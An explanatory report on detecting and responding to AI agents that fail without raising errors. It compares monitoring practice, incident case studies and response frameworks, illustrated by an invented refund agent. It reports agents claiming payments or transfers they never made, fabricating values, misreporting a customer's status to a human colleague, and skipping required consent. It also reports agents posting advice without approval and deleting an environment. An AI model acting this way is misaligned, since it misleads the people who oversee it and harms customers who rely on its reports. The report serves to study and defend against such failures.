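# Incident response for AI agents that fail without raising errors

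## What it means for an agent to fail without an error

Incident response is the work of noticing that something an organisation runs has gone wrong, judging how serious the problem is, stopping it, repairing the damage and finding the cause. In computing, the practice grew up around crashes, outages and break-ins. AI agents can fail less visibly. An agent can pay the wrong sum, or announce a payment it never made, while every error counter and health check around it stays normal. The organisation then gets no signal to start its response.

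### Agents, runs and tool calls

An *agent* is a language model that carries out a task in several steps by calling software tools. A *tool call* is a request the agent sends to other software, such as a database query or a payment. A *run* is one execution of the agent on one task, from request to final report. Iyer (2026) writes in *Risk Architecture for AI-Native Engineering Teams* that people approve few or none of the individual actions in such systems, so a single run can move money before anyone has looked at it.

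An invented online shop uses an agent to handle refunds. A customer writes that a kettle arrived broken. The agent calls one tool to fetch the order, a second to look up the refund rules and a third to send $48 back to the customer's card. Then it tells the customer that the money is on its way. The shop's ledger is the *system of record*, the database the organisation treats as the truth about an order, payment or account. The *run record* is the stored log of the run, with its inputs, tool calls, tool outputs, permissions, versions and final report.

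*Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) sorts an agent's actions into reads, which fetch information; writes, which change a database; and messages to the user. The kettle run has two reads, one write and one message, and any one of them can be wrong while the others are fine.

The refund agent handles 10,000 requests a day. If we assume, for easy arithmetic, that 1% of them end in a *silent failure*, that makes 100 a day, or about one every fourteen minutes if they are evenly spread over 24 hours. A silent failure is a wrong result or action that triggers no error, alert or admission by the agent.

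### The stages of incident response

Organisations usually divide the response into stages, and this report uses six: prepare, detect, assess, contain, recover and learn. For the shop, preparing means keeping run records and deciding in advance who may switch the agent off. Detecting means finding out that refunds are going wrong. Assessing means working out how many refunds are affected, how much money is involved and who needs to know. *Containment* means preventing further harm before the cause is known, perhaps by withdrawing the agent's access to the payment tool. Recovering means correcting the ledger, settling with customers and returning the agent to service. Learning usually takes the form of a *post-mortem*, a written analysis of the incident after it ends.

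Guides label the phases of incident response differently, but the labels matter little. The guide from the US standards institute NIST, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), replaces an older four-phase cycle with six functions (Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond, Recover) and tells organisations to use whichever model suits them best. Its one substantive change is that teams should often share a lesson as soon as they identify it, rather than wait for a review at the end as in the older cycle.

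The guide's definition of an incident fits the refund agent badly, though. It covers threats to the integrity, confidentiality or availability of information "without lawful authority", along with breaches of law or security policy, and every example involves an attacker. The refund agent has valid credentials and the shop's authorisation to pay refunds, and no attacker is involved. A team that waits for an event matching a security definition may never open an incident.

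Silent failures put most of the strain on detection, since assessment, containment and recovery cannot begin until somebody knows there is something to assess.

### What ordinary monitoring measures

Most software teams learn of problems from a *dashboard*, a page that summarises a service's main measurements, and from *alerts*, notifications that a measurement has crossed a limit. *Monitoring Distributed Systems*, a chapter on how Google's engineers monitor the company's services, recommends four measurements above all others: latency (how long a request takes), traffic (how many requests arrive), errors (how many requests fail) and saturation (how full the system is). Teams usually count errors using the status code that a web service returns with each response, where 200 means success and 500 means that the server failed.

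These measurements are easy to count, apply to almost any service, and do not require anyone to know the right answer to a request. The same chapter also supports keeping to them because alerts interrupt people, and people who get too many begin to skim or ignore them. Alerting rules should therefore be simple and represent a clear failure, and engineers should almost never raise an alert just because something seems odd. This is sound advice for a web server, but for an agent it would usually rule out an alert about a slow rise in the average refund, which merely seems odd.

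Now suppose the refund agent sends an instruction to refund $480 for the $48 kettle, on an order worth $520 in all. The payment tool checks that the order exists, that the amount is a number no larger than the order total and that the agent's credentials are valid. All of this holds. The tool sends the money and returns a 200. With invented figures, the shop's dashboard on a day with 100 such runs might look like this:

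| Panel | Reading on a bad day | Why 100 bad runs leave it unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 10,000 requests | A wrong refund is one request, just like a right one |
| Latency | Median run: 20 seconds | Sending $480 takes as long as sending $48 |
| Errors | 30 failed tool calls, all successful on a second try | The wrong refunds came back with status 200 |
| Saturation | 55% of capacity | The volume of work is the same |
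| Health check | Passing | The check tests only whether the server responds |
| Requests resolved | 99% | The count comes from the agent's own final reports |

Individual failed runs can look different from successful ones. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, found that failed runs in their data were longer than successful ones. But the median length of 10,000 runs hardly changes when 100 of them are longer. Iyer argues that conventional teams escalate on exceptions, error rates above a threshold and breaches of promised service levels, while most agent failures are visible only to someone who understands what the agent did. Iyer based this on a model of how teams work, not on observations of real teams, but triggers that count only exceptions, errors and breaches will miss a failure that produces none of them.

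Google's engineers count a response with status 200 and the wrong content as an error, and they say that only end-to-end tests can catch it. Such a test sends a request with a known right answer through the whole system and compares the result. The shop could do this with dummy orders. If the agent fails on a random 1% of requests, 100 dummy orders have a 63% chance of hitting at least one failure, and 300 have a 95% chance. If the failures are confined to a kind of request that no dummy order covers, running more of the same tests won't find them.

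### Gray failure

Cloud engineers encountered a version of this problem well before agents existed. *Gray Failure* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2017) draws on incidents at Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, to describe components that are neither working properly nor clearly dead. Its simplest example involves a heartbeat, a signal that a program sends at intervals to show that it is running. If the part of the program that serves requests gets stuck while the part that sends heartbeats keeps working, the failure detector registers the system as healthy even though customers get no response.

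A similar failure occurred in Azure. Some virtual machines (simulated computers that customers rent) had lost their network connection, for instance through a driver bug. The manager program that detects failures still received their heartbeats by a different route, through software on the host machine, so it registered no problem. Recovery began only when a user reported an issue.

Huang and colleagues turn this into a definition. A system contains an *observer*, which gathers information about the system's health, and a *reactor*, which acts on that information. A gray failure exists when at least one of the applications or people using the system observes that it is unhealthy while the observer finds it healthy. If both find it unhealthy, that is an ordinary crash, and repair soon follows. If only the observer finds a problem, the operators have an early warning. If neither does, the definition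 counts no failure. The problem has persisted, and seven years later Li and Huang (2024) were still presenting case studies from Azure in a conference talk, *Gray Failure*.

In *FailureAtlas*, Pandey and Singh (2026) apply the distinction to the software that connects applications to language models, sorting its faults into "loud" and "silent". They found one silent fault during a stress test. Two processes serving the same conversation each read its history, added a turn and wrote the history back, and the second overwrote the first. Turns vanished from what the model received and its answers got worse, but every request returned status 200. They conclude that the most severe faults in this kind of software are silent, but their catalogue of five faults, two of them silent, is far too small to establish that. They argue more persuasively that silent faults last because engineers fix what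 sets off an alarm.

Silent agent failures are worse than gray failures in one respect, because they may never lead to a crash. Huang and colleagues observed that gray failures tend to progress. A program with a memory leak slows down, then crashes, at which point the observer detects the problem. But when the refund agent sends money to the wrong people, nothing in its software fills up or wears out. The losses accumulate in the ledger, and the agent could go on at 1% indefinitely.

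### The report that the work was done

Agents also report on their own work. Naagarajan and Streif describe the basic pattern, in which the agent stops before the task is done, raises no error, and answers fluently. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, coined the term *fail-plausible* for systems that turn an internal error into coherent, false output. None of this requires an intention to deceive. In Wu's account, the model continues fluently from whatever text it has received, as its training led it to do.

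In a gray failure, as Huang and colleagues define it, at least one user can still tell that something is wrong, but the refund agent's message can mislead that user too. A customer who reads that $48 is on its way will wait some days before suspecting anything, and one who receives $480 may never report it. A manager looking through closed cases finds a tidy summary. The 2017 scheme would not count this as a failure because nobody has observed a problem, yet the ledger is wrong. Watching users more closely helps only up to a point, so the shop needs a comparison that depends on neither the dashboard nor what the agent wrote.

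An agent can also give a false report to someone inside its own organisation. Cao and colleagues examined runs from a benchmark in which agents serve simulated airline customers. In one, a customer with a delayed flight insisted that she was a Gold member. The agent looked up her profile, and the tool returned "regular". The agent then passed the case to a human colleague with a summary that described her as a Gold member and asked for an exception to be reviewed. The colleague would have had no obvious reason to doubt the summary. The benchmark gave the run full marks because it checked only that the agent had looked up the profile and left the database unchanged.

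### Four ways to fail silently

**A wrong value accepted from a tool.** The $480 refund could have happened because the order tool returned 480 when the price was 48. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) calls a response a *silent API failure* if it is well formed and has status 200 but contains a wrong number. A tool fault is *signalled* if the tool returns an error and *unsignalled* if it reports success. The agent's later steps may all be correct, and its final report will match its tool outputs, so the mistake can be found only by checking the price against a second source.

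**The agent reports an action it never performed.** The agent tells the customer that $48 is on its way, but the run record contains no payment call. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) calls this *false success*, meaning that the agent claims the task is complete when the state of the affected system shows it is not. Its share of failures ranged from 3% in one test domain to 45–48% in others. Cao and colleagues found airline runs in which the customer agreed to be transferred to a human but the agent never called the transfer tool. In a few of the runs they flagged, however, the simulator had ended the conversation before the agent could act. A related failure is *fabrication*, in which the agent asserts a specific value or result that nothing it received supports. One of the airline agents offered a $20 flight that appeared in no tool output.

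**An agent can misread a request and then correctly carry out the wrong action.** For example, a customer who ordered a kettle and a toaster complains about the kettle, and the agent refunds the toaster. The payment call, the ledger and the final report all agree, so comparing them doesn't reveal the mistake, which is visible only in the customer's original message. In one of the airline runs, the customer had agreed to pay $69 and the agent charged $209.

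**An agent can break a rule and still reach the right outcome.** The shop requires a photo of the damage before any refund, and the agent skips that step, but the kettle really was broken. Cao and colleagues call such runs *corrupt successes*. They count between 27% and 78% of the successes of three 2025 models as corrupt, though the label also covers runs in which the agent misinformed the customer. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) describes a mild example in which agents had to use a calculator tool for sums, but some did the arithmetic in their own text, for instance writing correctly that $248 plus $259 is $507.

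That sum is correct, so it is fair to ask whether the run failed at all. Many of the violations these studies count are minor. In *Willful Disobedience*, 449 of 723 recorded violations were cases of sending text and a tool call in the same message, and Cao and colleagues concede that their test treats every violation as equally disqualifying. Still, an agent that skips the photo will also skip it when the kettle is intact. It seems sensible for the shop to count a skipped check among the 100 bad runs when the rule protects money or customers, and to leave out formatting violations.

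One run can belong to more than one of these cases. An airline agent in the benchmark tried to rebook a flight with a payment method that the system refused, then switched to the customer's gift card without asking for the consent that the rules required. The final database exactly matched the benchmark's expected state. The agent had also told the customer that the second flight left at 5 p.m. when the tool output gave 11 p.m., so a real passenger would have waited six hours at the airport.

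## Silent failures in running systems, how long they last and who finds them

Few organisations publish what happened when one of their agents failed without raising an error. The most detailed record comes from an individual, Wu, who runs a personal assistant on a single Mac using OpenClaw, an open-source framework for agents that people talk to through WhatsApp and Discord. About 40 scheduled jobs collect notes and articles, pass them to language models and send Wu digests and analyses. The system went live in early March 2026, and Wu's study covers the eight weeks from 9 April to 2 June.

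By June the assistant had 4,286 unit tests, which each run a small piece of code and compare the result with the expected one. It also had 827 governance checks, which test daily whether the system still follows its owner's written rules. That is a lot of checking for a personal project. The study covers the 22 incidents that reached the live system, went on for a time while every automated indicator stayed green, and received a full post-mortem from the owner. Across these incidents, Wu counted at least 28 occasions when an error signal existed somewhere in the system but never reached a person in a form they could act on.

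### Five ways for an error to escape notice

Wu sorts the incidents by how the error escaped notice rather than by which job failed, because the same mechanism recurred in unrelated jobs.

| Mechanism | Incidents | One example | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The environment behaves unexpectedly | 1 | A text-processing program on the Mac stopped at malformed text and took the monitoring script down with it | 7 days |
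| The code rests on a wrong assumption | 4 | A component looked for a registry file in three places, the file was in a fourth, and the component carried on without its filter | 5 days |
| Other software swallows or dilutes the error | 5 | A model provider's free quota ran out, but the owner received only "502: Bad Gateway" | 2 days |
| The system turns bad input into confident falsehood | 4 | A digest announced a public release of the owner's project that had not happened | Hours to days (range for the whole class) |
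| Someone omits an operating step, or a diagnostic tool misleads | 8 | macOS refused to let scheduled jobs write to a backup disk | 60 days |

The unit tests for the missing registry file passed throughout because the test folders used the same wrong layout as the code. In a second incident of this kind, a program read the model's output by position, expecting three lines per item. The model sometimes left out a line, which moved every later field up by one, and the owner received messages with a separator string in place of the title. Tests that used only complete three-line items would not catch this error.

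An alert went out in the quota example, so "silent" is a slightly loose description. Three programs in sequence each passed on the error without its cause, and the alert that reached the owner was useless. Wu concedes that others might classify two or three of the 22 differently.

Many of these incidents are ordinary software faults in systems that happened to include a language model. The backup, for example, would have failed the same way on a Mac with no agent on it. For someone running a refund agent, the four fabrication incidents matter most, because the false output went to a person who had no reason to doubt it.

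### How a malformed character became a platform crisis

One of the assistant's nightly jobs looks for themes across about 290 notes. In the first stage a model extracts interesting signals from the notes. In the second, a model reads all the extracts and writes up the connections between them. Wu traces what went wrong link by link:

1. Text that the system had scraped contained a surrogate, which is half of a two-part character code and means nothing alone.
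2. The program that packed the text into a request failed on that character partway through, leaving the request cut off.
3. The next program in the chain rejected the broken request, correctly, with the message "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON".
4. The first-stage program wrote this message to its standard output, the channel that also carried its results. The program that had called it took everything on that channel for extracted signals and saved it.
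5. The second-stage model therefore received lines of error text where it expected themes. Its instructions told it to find connections, and it wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis". (Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models.)
6. The system sent the analysis to the owner as a routine digest.

The only error message in this chain was a correct one at step 3, which step 4 then treated as data. The most important part of the repair was a three-character change that sent diagnostic messages to the separate error channel, so they could no longer mix with results.

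Wu suggests that the model chose platform trouble because a story about it is the most likely to contain error codes. This is plausible, but a single output can't confirm it. The rest of the chain is better supported because it follows from how the programs handled their input and output. The refund agent could fail in the same way if the text of a payment error ended up in the field where the agent expects a payment reference.

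In another of the four incidents, the system saved one of its own alerts in the chat history as an assistant message. Thirty-six minutes later the owner asked about something unrelated, and the model replied with instructions for giving a system program full disk access. A language model turned bad input into fabrication in only three of the incidents, although the paper describes all four this way. In the other, the call to the model had failed, and a simple fallback script sent out leftover headings as a weekly review and recorded in a status file that a model had written them. Readers accepted the result for weeks, longer than the "hours to days" the paper gives for this class of failure.

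### How long the silence lasted

*Silence time* is the time from the start of a failure until a person notices it. Wu gives a range of 13 hours to 60 days. At 100 bad runs a day, the refund agent would issue about 54 wrong refunds in 13 hours and 6,000 in 60 days.

The agent caused the 13-hour case itself. After finishing a task, it wrote "task complete" in HEARTBEAT.md, a file it treated as scratch space. OpenClaw reserves that file name. When the file isn't empty, the framework prompts the model to answer with a fixed code word if nothing needs attention, then strips the code word from outgoing messages. Each component worked as designed, but the owner got an empty reply to every message for 13 hours.

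The failed backup went unnoticed for less than the reported 60 days, because people were already working on the problem for several weeks of that period. They tested and rejected six explanations, partly because the same macOS restriction was also blocking their diagnostic tools, which returned empty results that the investigators read as normal. The paper elsewhere calls the episode a 60-day investigation, so it is unclear how much of that time passed before anyone noticed. The lower end of the range is also uncertain, since the same class includes a nine-hour outage during which three separate alarms failed.

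The range does support a rough pattern. Faults in the code itself tended to surface at the next test or run. The faults that lasted for weeks were in places where no test ran, such as the operating system's permissions or the monitoring program. One new analysis job was written, tested and deployed but never ran, because nobody had added it to the schedule, so it left no log to search. Wu estimates that noticing these failures took ten to a hundred times as long as repairing them. If that holds even roughly elsewhere, the shop would gain far more from halving the time to notice a wrong refund than from halving the time to correct it.

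### Who noticed

Wu estimates that a person reading the assistant's output found about 70% of the failures. Investigations started with remarks like "this digest looks shallow" or a complaint that yesterday's analysis hadn't arrived. The owner then set aside half an hour a week to read the output as a user would, without coding, and those sessions kept finding more failures than the automated checks did. Running the software on the Mac instead of the Linux development machine exposed another group of failures. Unit tests found almost no failures.

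That last result follows largely from the selection rule. A fault that a test catches before release never reaches the live system, so it can't become one of the 22 incidents, as Wu acknowledges. The 4,286 tests may have stopped hundreds of other faults that the study could not count. The result therefore doesn't show that unit tests are useless for agents.

The 70% figure is also less precise than it looks, because the paper labels its shares "qualitative" and gives those for two of the other channels only as "high" and "rising".

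The paper also doesn't list who found each incident. The person reading the digests had built the system and knew how each one should look, which Wu acknowledges may be unusual. Nobody reads 10,000 refund runs a day that way, and each customer sees only one of them.

The owner and Claude, an AI model from Anthropic, classified the incidents together, and no independent person repeated the classification. Claude had also helped build the system and write the post-mortems, and it prepared the figures and drafted the paper under the owner's supervision. Wu discloses all this and has published the 22 post-mortems, so an outsider could redo the classification. The study could not include failures that were still undetected when it closed, and the longest-lasting one may be among them. The mechanisms probably occur in other systems, but the percentages come from one assistant on one computer.

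### Users who noticed before the developer

Large companies with dedicated engineering teams have had similar failures. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a fault of almost the same size as the refund agent's. From 5 August 2025, a routing error sent 0.8% of requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs, which made the answers worse. The company's evaluations did not detect the problem, partly because the model often recovers from isolated mistakes.

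Users began complaining in early August. Anthropic could not distinguish these complaints from the usual ones and opened an investigation only in late August. On 29 August a routine load-balancing change made the error far more common, and two days later it affected 16% of requests to the model in the worst hour. Engineers deployed a fix on 4 September, 30 days after the error began. Silence time in the strict sense may have been only a few days, since some users seem to have noticed early. The company then took about three weeks to treat the reports as evidence of a fault. The early complaints were hard to use because some of them may have had nothing to do with the routing error.

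The failures also clustered, because once the system had sent a user's request to a wrong server, it tended to send that user's next requests there too. A few users therefore had a badly degraded product while most saw nothing unusual, and their reports contradicted one another. If the shop's 1% fell mainly on customers who paid with one particular card, the complaints would be just as confusing, even though the average would still be 1%.

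A second bug, deployed on 25 August, occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. Although any reader could see the fault, the engineers didn't roll it back until 2 September, eight days later. Privacy rules slowed them down by limiting their access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback.

After these incidents Anthropic promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its live systems. In March and April 2026, users again noticed problems before the company did, this time in Claude Code, its coding agent. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces their complaints to three changes. In one, the company deliberately traded quality for speed, which it announced to users and later reversed. The change that resembles a silent failure was made on 26 March. To save money, the developers meant to delete the agent's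 old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour away, but a bug repeated the deletion at every later turn. The agent kept working but gradually lost its record of why it had chosen its actions, and users described it as forgetful and repetitive.

This change had passed human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and use by the company's own staff. Two unrelated changes made the bug hard to reproduce. One was an internal experiment with message queuing. The other changed how the product displayed the agent's reasoning, which hid the bug in most sessions, so the developers missed it even when they tested external builds. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April, after 15 days, and credits users' reports with making the fix possible. The third change, an instruction to keep answers short, shipped on 16 April after several weeks of testing had shown no loss. A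 broader set of evaluations then showed a 3% drop on one test, and the company withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

These are the developer's own accounts, and a company has reasons to present its failures as subtle, but they include a good deal that it might have preferred to leave out. They also show a weakness in relying on staff to try the product, because some staff were using a version meant for testing new features. The company now wants more of them to use the public version.

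### Advice that a person carries out

Sometimes a person makes the harmful change, acting on what the agent wrote. In March 2026 an engineer at Meta used an in-house agent to analyse a technical question that a colleague had posted on an internal forum. The agent posted its answer there without the engineer's approval. An employee followed the incorrect advice, and for almost two hours staff could access company and user data they were not authorised to see.

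The Information's *Inside Meta, a Rogue AI Agent Triggers Security Alert* reported the case from an internal incident report. Bonifield's follow-up for The Verge, *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026), adds that Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating. Nothing about the agent's answer looked like a fault. It appeared in the right thread, labeled as a bot's, and a human employee made the harmful change.

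Neither account says who noticed. The Information refers to a "major security alert", which could mean that an automatic alarm went off or that staff declared an incident. If an alarm went off, it was probably monitoring access to the data rather than the agent's behaviour. The failure went unnoticed for at most two hours, the length of the exposure. That is very short compared with the cases above. Large companies already monitor for unauthorised access to user data, but nobody has a comparable alarm for bad advice.

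Meta's spokesperson told Bonifield that no user data was mishandled, that the agent only answered a question, and that further checks by the engineer who acted on the answer would have prevented the incident. This account is fair but incomplete, because posting to the forum was also an action, and nobody had approved it. The engineer was in much the same position as the human colleague in the airline benchmark who received a summary describing a regular customer as a Gold member.

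Amazon had a case of the same type in the same month, though the events around it were highly visible. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) summarises Financial Times reporting that the company's retail site suffered four high-severity incidents in one week. One of them kept shoppers from checking out, seeing prices or opening their accounts for six hours. More than 22,000 users reported the problem to the outage tracker Downdetector (Fortune, 2026), so no one needed a special check to find it.

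Amazon says that in one of the incidents an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. This earlier failure was quieter because the advice presumably looked to the engineer like any other answer based on company documentation. The case resembles that of the refund agent that accepts a price of $480 from the order tool, except that the wiki had probably once been correct. Amazon does not say how long the wrong advice went unnoticed or who traced the incident back to it. It also does not connect the advice to the six-hour outage, and it would be wrong to assume a connection.

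The extent to which AI contributed to the other incidents is disputed. According to Financial Times reporting relayed by Roytburg, an internal document first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, but someone deleted the phrase before the meeting the document was written for. Amazon says that only one incident involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. It calls the cause of that one incident "unrelated to AI" because its systems let a user error spread too far. The two descriptions of that incident can both be true, since the bad advice started it and weak limits on what one engineer could change made it large.

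Employees have described other outages at Amazon's cloud division in which an agent acted directly. In one, according to Futurism's *Internal Saboteur*, which draws on the same newspaper, the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Newspapers report outages like these because customers notice them, which limits what public records can show about silent failures.

### What public collections leave out

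*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) has the widest scope. It sorts 695 incidents, drawn from the AIAAIC repository and the AI Incident Database, both public, into 12 overlapping kinds of failure. Two researchers independently coded a fifth of the incidents and agreed well, a check that the study of the personal assistant lacked. The paper uses "agent" broadly. In 453 incidents the user took part at every step, as with a chatbot, and only 242 involved high autonomy, where the agent led the work.

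| Stage | Kind of failure | Incidents | Of which high autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| During the task | Unclear whether or in what role an AI is acting | 88 | 25 |
| | Unclear where information came from | 224 | 40 |
| | User can't see what the agent is doing | 38 | 19 |
| | User can't pause or limit the agent | 81 | 36 |
| | Agent goes beyond the request | 261 | 91 |
| Once something is wrong | Failure goes undetected | 152 | 38 |
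| | No time to intervene | 60 | 54 |
| | Attempt to stop or hand over fails | 42 | 17 |
| | No effective repair | 42 | 20 |
| Over time | Behaviour drifts | 56 | 13 |
| | Agent's authority extends too far | 44 | 28 |
| | User becomes dependent | 54 | 5 |

In the 152 undetected failures, 22% of the total, nobody noticed an error before it affected later actions or other people. In one, the consultancy Deloitte gave an Australian government department a A$440,000 report that contained invented references and an invented quotation from a court judgment. An academic outside the firm spotted them after publication. In another, an agent from the company Lovable wrote a login check with reversed logic, which admitted the people it should have blocked. More than 170 applications went live with the flaw, and one of them exposed 18,697 user records.

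The 22% covers only failures that eventually came to light, so it can't be read as the share of all agent failures that are silent. For each of the 152 failures to enter the public collection, somebody had to notice it, it had to become public, and an editor had to add it. The $480 refund would probably be missing because nobody would notice it. Wang and colleagues say that failures which organisations catch internally, or which nobody notices, rarely appear in the collection, and they draw no conclusions about how common each kind is.

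Coverage is patchy even for incidents that became public. Among 20 entries with "agent" in the title in one collection and 16 in the other, only six incidents appeared in both. Entries can also be wrong or one-sided. OECD's *AI-Assisted Code Changes Cause Major Outages at Amazon* (2026), an entry in its incident monitor with an AI-generated summary, attributes the outages to AI-assisted code and says they affected Amazon's cloud services. Amazon denies both claims, but the summary doesn't mention the dispute.

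The two collections also omit facts that an incident team would want. Wang and colleagues list the agent's level of autonomy, how many actions it had taken since a person was last involved, whether there was a checkpoint, whether anyone could undo the result and who bore the harm. Wu would add how long the incident went unnoticed and who noticed it. No one has published those two facts for the 152 undetected failures as a group, so the shop can't look up how long failures in agents like its own typically go unnoticed. It would have to start recording this for each incident it finds.

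## Choosing an incident response framework and naming an owner

Someone has to open an incident before anyone can record how long it went unnoticed. An incident response framework sets out in advance what counts as an incident, who declares it and what happens next. Several organizations have written frameworks for AI systems, usually based on the NIST guide, whose definition of an incident is a poor fit for the refund agent's failure. The shop needs to know whether the newer frameworks better cover 100 bad refunds a day with no alarm and no attacker.

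### What each framework is for

The NIST guide covers cybersecurity risk in general and was not written with AI in mind, as Japan's AI Safety Institute notes in its *AI-IRS Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026).

The *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), is the longest of the AI-specific documents. CoSAI, a project of the standards body OASIS, wrote it to help security teams limit the damage when someone exploits an AI system. The framework's plan has five phases: preparation, detection and analysis, containment, eradication and recovery, and post-incident work.

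CoSAI gives two lists of incidents that don't quite agree. The list in the summary includes performance failures, such as accuracy that declines as the incoming data changes, and "unexpected/harmful outputs", which would cover a wrong refund. The list in the main text sorts incidents by the route of attack and the affected part of the system, and nearly every entry describes an attack. Its closest entry to the refund agent is "rogue agentic AI", which means an agent that takes unexpected actions, such as an assistant that closes a curtain when its user says thanks.

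CoSAI tells teams to judge severity by how far the failure reaches, which regulators it concerns and how it affects customers. Each organisation then writes its own criteria into its playbooks, the procedures for particular kinds of incident. CoSAI also supplies a sample matrix of roles. An incident commander, who directs the response, is accountable for declaring an incident and for taking the model offline, and an AI engineer carries out both. Lawyers are accountable for public statements, which communications staff prepare. CoSAI wants business stakeholders on the response team, but the matrix does not include the manager whose money the agent pays out. CoSAI invites organisations to adapt the matrix, and the shop should add that manager.

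The AI Safety Institute's book is shorter and more conceptual, with practical guides to follow. It defines an AI incident as behaviour that departs from ethical norms or safety standards in unexpected ways and exceeds the risk tolerance of society or the organisation. A *tolerance* is a level of error or harm that an organisation fixes in advance. The book lists losses from agents' automated transactions as a harm, so a $480 refund for a kettle may qualify, though it is not obviously a breach of ethics or safety. There are no grades of severity above this single threshold. The book puts senior executives in charge, such as the chief AI officer and the chief information security officer.

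The book rates a system on two qualities. *Observability* is how well people can follow what the system is doing and why. *Controllability* is how well they can limit the damage without stopping everything. If the shop can see which refunds are wrong but can't block payments, it has observability without controllability, and the losses keep growing. In the opposite case, the shop can switch the agent off but can't tell which part has failed, so it stops all 10,000 requests a day to prevent 100 bad ones.

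The two AI documents also differ in how they describe the NIST guide they both start from. CoSAI presents the guide as six functions, while the AI Safety Institute presents it as the four stages that the current revision replaced.

*Operational recovery and consumption monitoring*, part of the guidance on agents from AWS, Amazon's cloud division, is meant to help organisations restore service after an agent fails and stop agents that run out of control. Its main tools are automatic cutoffs, fallbacks and *runbooks*, which are step-by-step instructions that staff rehearse and can follow without the agent. It sets out five levels of organisational maturity instead of incident stages and severities. At the lowest level, the first person to notice a failure deals with it. At the third, cutoffs and fallbacks cover every outside service the agent depends on, and staff talk through emergencies in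 exercises. The fourth adds a target recovery time for each kind of failure and regular reviews of whether the agent still suits the business. The descriptions name AWS products from the third level up, but the advice doesn't depend on them.

### What starts a response when no alert fires

Even without an alarm or an attacker, each framework offers some way to begin a response, with an obstacle attached.

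| Framework | Nearest trigger | Obstacle for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| NIST guide | A breach of law, security policy or acceptable-use policy | Refund rules usually sit outside those policies |
| CoSAI | A complaint, an internal report or a check on a sample of high-risk operations | Triage then asks whether this is a security incident |
| AI Safety Institute | Behaviour beyond the organisation's risk tolerance | Someone must set the tolerance and measure errors against it |
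| AWS | A scheduled review of the agent against current business rules | The review may never examine individual refunds |

CoSAI's channels are the most practical of these because a customer or an accounts clerk can use them without knowing anything about AI. But if a clerk reports a $480 refund for a $48 kettle, the team that receives the report has to confirm that it is a security incident and classify it by type of attack. No attack took place, so the team could close the report or send it to customer service, where it would be treated as just another overpayment.

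Under the NIST definition, breaching an acceptable-use policy counts as an incident. These policies normally tell employees what they may do with company systems, but the shop could write one for its agent. If the policy barred refunds above the price of the returned item, the $480 payment would be an incident. This workaround is a little artificial, but it would let the shop keep its existing security procedures and forms.

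The AI Safety Institute's definition covers the bad refunds more naturally because it depends on the organisation's tolerance, not on anyone's intent. If the shop tolerates errors in 0.5% of refunds, an error rate of 1% is an incident whatever the cause. But the shop can't know the rate until someone compares refunds with orders. The institute expects conventional security monitoring to be the first to detect many AI incidents, but such monitoring misses silent failures.

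Its invented scenarios show the same gap. In one, which involves no attacker, a supplier accidentally trains a company's assistant on mislabelled data, and the assistant's wrong instructions damage relations with a business partner. In the improved version, an automated responder traces the fault to the mislabelled data, but only after "an anomaly was detected", with no explanation of how.

Another scenario closely resembles the refund shop's case. A call-centre assistant starts telling customers that all returns are free, and the company finds out from social media and a surge in returns. An attacker had planted the instruction in the list of common questions that the assistant consults. The institute says better monitoring would have spotted the suspicious edit and switched to a backup list. That might not help if an employee had entered the wrong policy by mistake, because an authorised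 edit in ordinary language may not look suspicious.

AWS describes another cause of failure, which it calls "silent drift". Managers change a business rule, nobody updates the agent, and the agent keeps applying the old rule without error. Regularly comparing the agent's instructions with current policy would catch this. But if the shop compared them once a quarter, a change just after one review could lead to about 9,000 bad refunds before the next. AWS's fourth maturity level shortens this delay with automatic notices whenever a policy changes.

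The shop could combine these parts by keeping CoSAI's reporting channels, dropping the question about attackers, and writing its own definition of an incident. Under that definition, an incident exists when refunds, or statements to customers about refunds, disagree with the orders, the ledger or the refund rules by more than the tolerance. Staff would record a single wrong refund as a defect, and open an incident when one defect, or several together, exceeded the tolerance.

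### Requiring proof before the agent acts

All four frameworks mostly apply after something has gone wrong. An agent that refuses to act without enough evidence would cause fewer incidents. *CAGE-1* (Sure, 2026), an independent report by a single author, describes how an organisation might evaluate agents for this ability.

Sure's central test applies just before an action "binds", meaning before money leaves, a record changes or a customer receives a commitment. At that point the system should be able to prove that the agent has the authority to act, that company policy allows the action, and that the evidence for it is adequate and current. If any proof is missing, the system should hold the action, refuse it, narrow it or *escalate* it (pass it to someone with more authority or expertise). In Sure's example, a finance agent may prepare a $75,000 payment, but the system holds the instruction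 until the required approval exists. If a customer claims for a kettle and a toaster but sends a photo of only the kettle, the refund agent might narrow the action by refunding $48 and holding the rest.

The system also writes a receipt for each decision, with the policy version, the evidence and the outcome. Evaluators can replay the case under changed conditions to see whether the decision changes as it should. They score the agent on 12 dimensions, including tool safety, human oversight and incident readiness, and then approve, restrict or reject it, or send it back for repair.

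Such a gate would have mixed results against the four kinds of silent failure. It would hold a refund that lacked the required photo. It could also stop the agent from announcing a payment it never made, if the shop treated the announcement as an action and required a payment reference as evidence. Sure lists customer communications among the actions that need control.

However, the $480 refund would probably pass, just as it passed the payment tool's own checks, because the wrong price was recent and came from an authorised source. The receipt would then certify a wrong payment as properly controlled. A refund for the toaster instead of the kettle would also pass, unless the shop required the gate to compare the payment with the customer's own words.

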